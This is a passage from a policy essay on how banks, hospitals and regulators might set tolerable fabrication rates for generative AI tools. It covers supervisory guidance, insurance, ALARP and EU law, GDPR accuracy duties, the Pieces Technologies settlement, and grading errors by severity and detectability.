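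Current models are probably far from meeting the stricter version. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect. At that rate, 1,000 outputs with 20 claims each would contain 160 errors, or 160 times the audit limit. The comparison is rough because the tests did not cover audits, and a model that works from a company's own records should do better. Lijo's experiment with company filings is closer to a bank's work. In that experiment, 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure when the AI reviewer's expected error rate was too low.

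Numbers should be easier to check than most text. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend having ordinary software recalculate tables, test whether values fall in a plausible range, and match company names against a master list. These checks cost almost nothing per figure, so a firm would struggle to justify skipping them. But a summary that gives last year's revenue as this year's would pass all three, because the figure is real and in a plausible range.

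Another control restricts a model's output to a fixed format, such as an invoice number followed by a date and a total. This can eliminate malformed entries, but the model can still put an invented total in the right place. A supplier that advertised a 100% success rate might mean only that every output followed the format.

### What financial supervisors require

None of the main American, British or Singaporean supervisors sets a maximum fabrication rate. They mostly expect each firm to decide how much risk it will take and choose controls to match.

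#### The United States

From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which covers aggregate risk and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, one of the other two regulators, announced the change to all national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

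A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are novel and changing rapidly. The guidance does cover other AI models, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of default. A bank might therefore have detailed procedures for testing its credit model but none for testing the chatbot that explains the credit decision to the customer.

The outcomes analysis recommended in the old guidance would be hard to apply to a chatbot anyway. It compares a model's output with what later happened. A bank can do this with predicted defaults because borrowers eventually repay or don't. No later event shows whether a contract summary was accurate, so somebody has to check it against the contract.

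The rest of the guidance would transfer more easily. It has banks set their own performance thresholds and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that persistently falls outside them. It also has them validate models they buy from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps its code and data secret. A bank could apply all of this to a fabrication rate. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

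The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative AI despite the exclusion, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use it. Because the regulators are still gathering basic information, they seem unlikely to set a numerical limit soon.

Brokers have a separate regulator, FINRA. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a section on trends in generative AI, which Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) describes as new. According to Dewan's *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*, the report includes hallucinations among the risks it raises about AI agents. An agent can act on its own fabrication, for example by placing an order based on an invented price, so a firm can't count on a person to notice the error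 first.

#### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further than the American bank regulators by including generative AI. It proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025) and issued the final version in October 2026. The guidelines cover every kind of AI, including AI from outside suppliers. Firms should meet the first set of expectations by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

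Firms can adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). This is reasonable for a sector that includes both global banks and small brokers. But it also means two banks could measure the same fabrication rate in the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is tolerable, and their customers would have no way of knowing.

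Singapore's banks have also written their own guidance, with a foreword from MAS. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at its members. It lists hallucination and failure to meet "performance thresholds" as separate risks. A bank that treats them separately could set a threshold for overall accuracy but none for fabrications, even though an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish invented answers from declined questions.

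Britain divides the work between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, published principles on model risk in 2023 that extend to AI models. The Financial Conduct Authority relies largely on general rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty suits mis-selling better than a limit on the bank's own losses would, because it focuses on what happens to the customer.

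### Tolerances set by contract

A bank can also agree a limit with its supplier. Glia, which sells customer-service software to banks, offers a contractual guarantee against hallucinations. According to FF News, generative AI works out what a customer is asking, while an approvals framework governs what the customer is told. This comes close to zero tolerance for invented text. But accurate text can still mislead a customer, for example if someone asks about the fee for repaying a mortgage early and gets the approved text about personal loans. The wording of the guarantee would determine who pays for that kind of error.

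Insurance can set a limit above zero on the fabrication rate. In 2025 Armilla, a company backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover for losses from AI systems that perform worse than they did when it assessed them. But other insurers have moved to exclude AI losses, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A bank with such an exclusion must pay for the results of fabrications itself, so its directors' risk appetite has to cover the whole loss.

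An insurance policy with a trigger needs an agreed test. Suppose it pays when more than 2% of answers contain a major fabrication, and the parties check a sample of 1,000 answers a year. If the true rate is 1.5%, the sample will exceed the limit about 8% of the time and the insurer will pay by mistake. If the true rate is 2.5%, the sample will stay within the limit nearly one time in five and the bank will get nothing. The sample size and the definition of a fabrication therefore matter as much as the 2% limit.

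The trigger is also a poor guide to what society should tolerate, because an insurer can cover a tool with a high fabrication rate by charging a high premium, as it can for a dangerous driver. The premium would be more informative. If cover for one chatbot costs five times as much as cover for another that does the same job, the bank should find out why.

Shared models make this insurance risky to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of a £10 million claim in any year. The expected cost is £10 million a year. If the errors are independent, claims will reach £50 million in only about one year in 290. If all the banks use one model and always claim together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer will owe £1 billion in an average of one year in 100. The insurer could limit how many customers of the same model it covers, which would give banks a reason to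 choose different models.

### Internal research, chatbots and published accounts

The same fabrication rate can be tolerable in one part of a bank and far too high in another. When only money is at stake, a check is worth its cost if the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the average loss it prevents per error. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that every check works.

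| Use | Check | Cost | Average loss from an error | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Analyst compares a figure with the filing | £2 | £100 | 2% |
| Chatbot, everyday questions | Person reads the answer first | £1 | £2 | 50% |
| Chatbot, everyday questions | Software compares the answer with the bank's terms | 1p | £2 | 0.5% |
| Chatbot, questions about buying a product | Person reads the answer first | £1 | £250 | 0.4% |
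| Published accounts | Accountant traces a figure to the ledger | £20 | £100,000 | 0.02% |

A bank can tolerate the highest rate of uncorrected errors in internal research, because colleagues may question a surprising figure before anybody trades on it and the bank is risking its own money. The tolerable rate is lower for research the bank sends to clients, because they haven't agreed to the bank's risk appetite and may not know that a model wrote the first draft.

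For everyday questions to the chatbot, the 50% means only that paying somebody to read every answer would be wasteful, not that the rate is tolerable. The bank should use the software check instead, and refund customers who lose money because of errors it misses. If the fabrication rate on questions about mortgages, pensions and investments is above 0.4%, the bank would do better to have a person read the answer or take over the conversation.

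The tolerable rate for published accounts is so low that testing whether a model meets it is hardly worthwhile. To show that fewer than 0.02% of figures are wrong, a company would need about 15,000 figures without an error, and its annual report may contain only a few thousand. Tracing every figure the model supplied would be less work. The company could still use the model to draft the text around the figures, but a sentence such as "demand remained strong in all regions" also needs evidence, and software that checks numbers won't detect when that evidence is missing.

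## What have regulators objected to?

An approach based on British safety law lets cost limit safety and judges a tool by its average error rate, and regulators have objected to both. The European Commission has twice opposed letting cost limit a safety duty, and medical device makers in Europe still can't easily cite expense to justify not reducing a risk further. This is the most serious challenge to using ALARP for fabrications. The other objections are that an average error rate doesn't answer the complaint of someone harmed by a false statement, that a published rate can mislead, and that a percentage doesn't show how serious the errors are. These objections restrict what a fabrication rate can be used for, but they don't rule out setting one.

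### Britain's dispute with the European Commission

In 1989 the European Community adopted a directive that required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". Its preamble said that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. Britain and Ireland had asked unsuccessfully for the words "reasonably practicable" to qualify the duty, but Britain kept them in its own law. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, saw this as the British government continuing a political fight it had already lost.

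The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice in 2005. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), it argued that British employers could escape responsibility by showing that a precaution was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Britain replied that its courts applied this test objectively, without considering the employer's finances, and that it had long been among the Community countries with the fewest workplace accidents.

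The Commission accepted that a workplace need not be free of risk, and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precaution. It mainly wanted the employer to remain responsible if an accident happened. The court dismissed the case because the directive did not require liability without fault, and because the Commission had not shown how the British wording weakened the duty to keep workers safe. The court did not rule that employers may weigh cost against safety.

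The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Mengozzi, thought they may not. According to McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, he too recommended dismissing the case but considered the British test incompatible with the directive. In his view, the question was whether a precaution was technically feasible. His opinion was not binding, though McDonald called it highly persuasive. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, thought the judgment left open how far "reasonably practicable" could limit duties in other British regulations based on European directives. Stewart also noted that the defence hardly ever worked for employers prosecuted under the main Act. Ireland kept the phrase but redefined it to excuse little more than exceptional events.

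Technical feasibility gives no point at which to stop reducing fabrications. Suppose the hospital with the hypothetical note-taking tool keeps adding readers at £3 million a year each, and each catches half of the fabrications that everyone before them missed. The first extra reader prevents one serious harm every two years. The tenth prevents one about every thousand years, at a cost of about £3 billion per harm prevented. Adding all ten is technically feasible, and so is switching the tool off, which would remove its fabrications but leave patients with the errors doctors make in unaided notes.

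The Commission's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. A hospital that decides a second reader is too expensive could still compensate every patient injured by a missed fabrication. With one serious harm a year, valued at £200,000, compensation would cost far less than the reader. It would also move some of the risk from the patient to the hospital that chose to take it, and give the hospital a reason to look for cheaper precautions. However, a patient would first have to discover that a false line in the notes had caused the injury.

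### "As far as possible" in medical device law

The Commission had more success with medical devices. Manufacturers manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, whose guidance mentioned ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), but the European directives on devices required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission formally objected to the standard in 2010. CEN, a European standards body, then kept the main text unchanged but added annexes listing seven ways the standard departed from the directives.

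CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) would rule out much of the approach for a manufacturer that followed the annexes.

| Part of the approach | Position in the annexes |
|---|---|
| A broadly acceptable band | The manufacturer must reduce every risk, however small |
| A maximum rate chosen in advance | The manufacturer may not apply its own limit before reducing all risks and weighing them against the benefit |
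| A disproportion factor | Economic considerations do not count |
| Stopping when the risk is acceptable | The manufacturer must apply further types of control unless they would not improve safety |
| Warning users about errors | The warning earns no credit for reducing risk |

The best reply came from notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale, and industry associations. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) argued that a strict reading of "as far as possible" would leave manufacturers not knowing when to stop reducing risk, and could make safe devices unaffordable. It also cited the preamble of the main directive, which says that references to reducing risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. That is hard to reconcile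 with the annexes' claim that economic considerations must be excluded.

The group suggested that manufacturers stop reducing a risk when they meet a recognised standard or, where none exists, the best current practice. This resembles HSE's reliance on relevant good practice. The group also held that information for users can count as a control if it tells them how to avoid a danger, but not if it only states that some danger remains. That distinction would be useful for AI tools. "Check every allergy against the recording" might get some credit as a control if doctors follow it, while "AI can make mistakes" would get none.

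Employees of Philips, Siemens and Roche helped write the paper. Those companies had an obvious interest in a looser rule, and the Commission did not accept it. But the group's argument about the preamble is based on the directive's wording, and the group was right that a duty without a stopping point is unworkable.

Under the EU's current medical device regulation, reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A vendor could therefore reject a filter that removed a few more fabrications but also deleted many true statements that doctors needed. The vendor could not reject a filter merely because it was expensive, unless the expense would reduce the benefit to patients, for instance by keeping the device off the market.

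The MHRA notes that the essential requirements of the old European directive still govern medical devices in Great Britain. A hospital and its vendor could therefore face different tests for the same tool. Both would have to adopt the £10,000 automatic check. A hospital applying HSE's test could refuse the more powerful checking model because its cost, £3 a note, was 17 times the value of the harm it prevented. To refuse it, the vendor would have to argue that the preamble's mention of economics allowed it to.

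### Residual risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the idea of a tolerable rate. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risk remaining after their controls is acceptable. High-risk systems include some that help judges research the law and some that assess borrowers' creditworthiness, but a bank's customer-service chatbot usually wouldn't be one.

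The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, and its wording on cost can be read in two ways. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which sounds like Mengozzi's test. But the article covers only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that an extremely expensive precaution is not reasonable. A regulator could answer that "reasonably" limits which risks the article covers, not how much the provider must spend on them.

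In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered the earlier proposal's criterion, "as far as possible", unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred European Parliament amendments that introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, because deciding what risk is acceptable involves values as well as measurements. The same applies to fabrication rates, so nobody else would have a reason to accept a 1% rate that a vendor chose by itself.

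In Europe, then, the objection to cost means a manufacturer can't argue that its device is safe enough because the next improvement is too expensive. The objection is compatible with accepting that some fabrications will remain and that somebody must decide how many are tolerable. Even the 2012 annexes let a manufacturer sell a device if its benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

### False statements about a person

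Li and colleagues describe two cases in which ChatGPT made false accusations against real people. When a Norwegian user asked what it knew about him, it invented a story that he had murdered his children. It also accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. Knowing that such errors were rare would not have consoled either man. If a chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about named people and invents a crime in one answer per million, it falsely accuses ten people a year.

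Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives such people a legal argument, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase what is inaccurate. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb took up the Norwegian's case in 2025. It had already complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also block other information about him. Blocking may suit a private person who never wanted to appear in a chatbot's answers, but it is a poor remedy for a politician whose record voters want to look up.

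The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce reported in 2024 that warning users about the system's limited reliability was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations only to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, judged by the purpose for which they use the data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which consulted on generative AI in 2024, considers that this purpose determines how accurate a model's output must be. It expects accuracy from a model that summarises customers' complaints, but not from one that helps game designers invent storylines. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's regulator recommends measures such as looking up sources, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. Like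 ALARP, the principle imposes a duty to take precautions, and measuring the fabrication rate would help to show whether those precautions work.

The objection applies to medicine, law and finance as well as to chatbots that make false claims about people. Every clinical note is about an identifiable patient and is meant to guide treatment, so it needs to be highly accurate. In law, an invented memory in a witness statement concerns a real person, but an invented case usually doesn't. In finance, a false statement about a customer's debts is personal data, while a wrong answer about the fee on a savings account generally isn't.

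An organisation therefore needs a way to correct individual errors as well as a limit on their average number. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors who catch 90% of major fabrications still sign 1,000 false notes a year. If patients could read their notes and reported a tenth of these errors, the hospital would learn of 100 that its doctors had missed. Correcting them at £50 each would cost £5,000 a year.

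Whether the hospital should use the tool at all depends on the tool's fabrication rate. But once a patient has pointed out a false line in her record, the hospital has to correct it, whatever the rate is.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, it reported that the software had written more than 1 million summaries, for more than 72,000 patients, within seven months of going live (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company also reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, which it guaranteed by contract, and said it was on track for less than one error in a million summaries.

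Even this announcement was easy to misread. A line at the top gave the hallucination rate as "<.001", without a percentage sign or the word "severe". As a proportion, .001 is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. A buyer who read it as a percentage would have thought the limit was 1 in 100,000.

The company later did advertise a rate that low. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces claimed a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000. The two rates are equal, so a reader would have had trouble telling how the categories differed. By then the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rates were per summary, the 2023 limit would allow up to 5,400 severe hallucinations among them, and the later limit up to 54.

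The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated the claims under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software and giving it patients' data in real time. The Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. It did not give a rate measured by the investigators.

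The settlement imposed no fine. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces must explain clearly what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, its known limitations and risks, and which misuses make errors more likely. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the terms run for five years and that the state can check compliance periodically.

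Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only how the company reported its rate and did not mention product safety. It added that there was no evidence of risk to the public, and that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. It also said it had signed to show leadership and transparency, and that the state could end the agreement after as little as a year if asked.

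The public record doesn't show who was right about the rate. The company fairly pointed out that there was no common classification, but that was also a reason not to advertise such a precise number without explaining it. Supporting that number would have required about 300,000 error-free cases.

A company could also arrive at a figure like this without lying. Suppose a tool makes a severe error in 1 summary in 1,000, and the vendor counts only the errors that doctors report. If doctors report one in a hundred of these, the vendor will record a rate of 1 in 100,000. Nothing indicates that Pieces calculated its rate this way, but a buyer who sees only the figure can't rule it out. The buyer also can't tell whether the rate applies before or after human review, which matters because the company listed human supervision among its methods for keeping errors low.

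Marketing can also affect how carefully people use a tool. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces as saying that its product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The line refers only to writing notes, but a doctor who read it alongside a claim of one severe error in 100,000 might reasonably have concluded that checking them was a waste of time.

The settlement is a reason to publish rates properly. Texas did not forbid the company to state a rate, and hospitals would have been worse off without one. A rate is useful to a buyer if it comes with the unit counted, the definition of a severe error, the number of cases checked, who checked them, and the version of the model. Regulators should treat a rate published without these details as advertising.

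### Severity and detection

Even an accurate fabrication rate can leave out most of what matters about a tool's errors. Participants in the MHRA's 2025 workshop pointed out that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations or the setting in which they read the text. For example, a false statement in a summary for a large meeting can mislead everyone there, and one in a patient's record can later distort research that uses the data.

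Suppose two tools each write 1 million notes a year and put a major fabrication in 1% of them. The first tool's fabrications are absurd doses. Doctors miss 2% of these, and one in 100 of the missed ones causes serious harm. The second tool's are false allergy lines. Doctors miss 60% of these, and one in 500 of the missed ones causes serious harm.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd doses | 9,000 | 1,000 |
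| False allergy lines | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Absurd doses missed | 180 | 20 |
| False allergy lines missed | 600 | 5,400 |
| Serious harms a year | 3 | 11 |

Tool B does almost four times as much harm at the same fabrication rate because its errors look normal. A buyer who looked only at severity would make the wrong choice, because a missed dose is five times as dangerous as a missed allergy line.

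Real errors may be more like Tool B's. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, while outright inventions were less common and severe cases were rare. Longer summaries were more complete but no more faithful to their sources. Li and colleagues argue that regulators who reward accuracy alone may make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people check a more accurate system less. They call this the accuracy paradox. Their argument is a good reason to measure how people use a tool, but not to prefer a less accurate one.

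Some researchers have started to grade errors by their consequences. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures in a system's reviews of 148 patients. An experienced clinician rated each failure from no harm to death, based on what would probably happen if someone followed the system's recommendation without further review. This separates trivial errors from dangerous ones, but by design it leaves out the chance that a doctor would notice the error.

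Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a method from engineering, lists the ways a system can fail and scores each for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily somebody would detect it. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to clinical summaries. Eight experts drew up a list of 14 failure modes and a five-point scale for each score. Reviewers then applied them to 36 discharge summaries that an open model had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

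By the second round, the reviewers' agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures had occurred, and good on severity and detectability. This suggests that different hospitals could grade errors in roughly the same way, which would partly provide the common classification that Pieces said was missing. But four patients are too few to show how often each failure happens. The reviewers also estimated how detectable each error was rather than measuring whether busy doctors detect it, and experts who have just found an error may overestimate how obvious it is.

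Engineers often multiply these three scores to rank failures, but the ranking can mislead because a score of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 2. An error that scores 5 for severity and 1 for each of the others gets a product of 5, while one that scores 2 on all three gets 8, so an error that would kill a patient can rank below one that would waste an afternoon. Where a hospital can measure real frequencies and catch rates, it should use those and keep the scores for deciding which errors to measure first.

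The formula for a patient's yearly risk already includes a catch rate and a chance of harm, so this objection is mainly a reason not to use a single percentage to approve or compare tools. The remedy is to apply the formula to each important type of error separately and add up the results, though this takes more work. Planting 50 errors of each type to measure how often doctors catch them would mean 700 planted errors for 14 failure modes, or about 23 for each of 30 doctors. A hospital could start with the few types that seem most dangerous and hardest to spot, such as false allergies and plausible but wrong doses.
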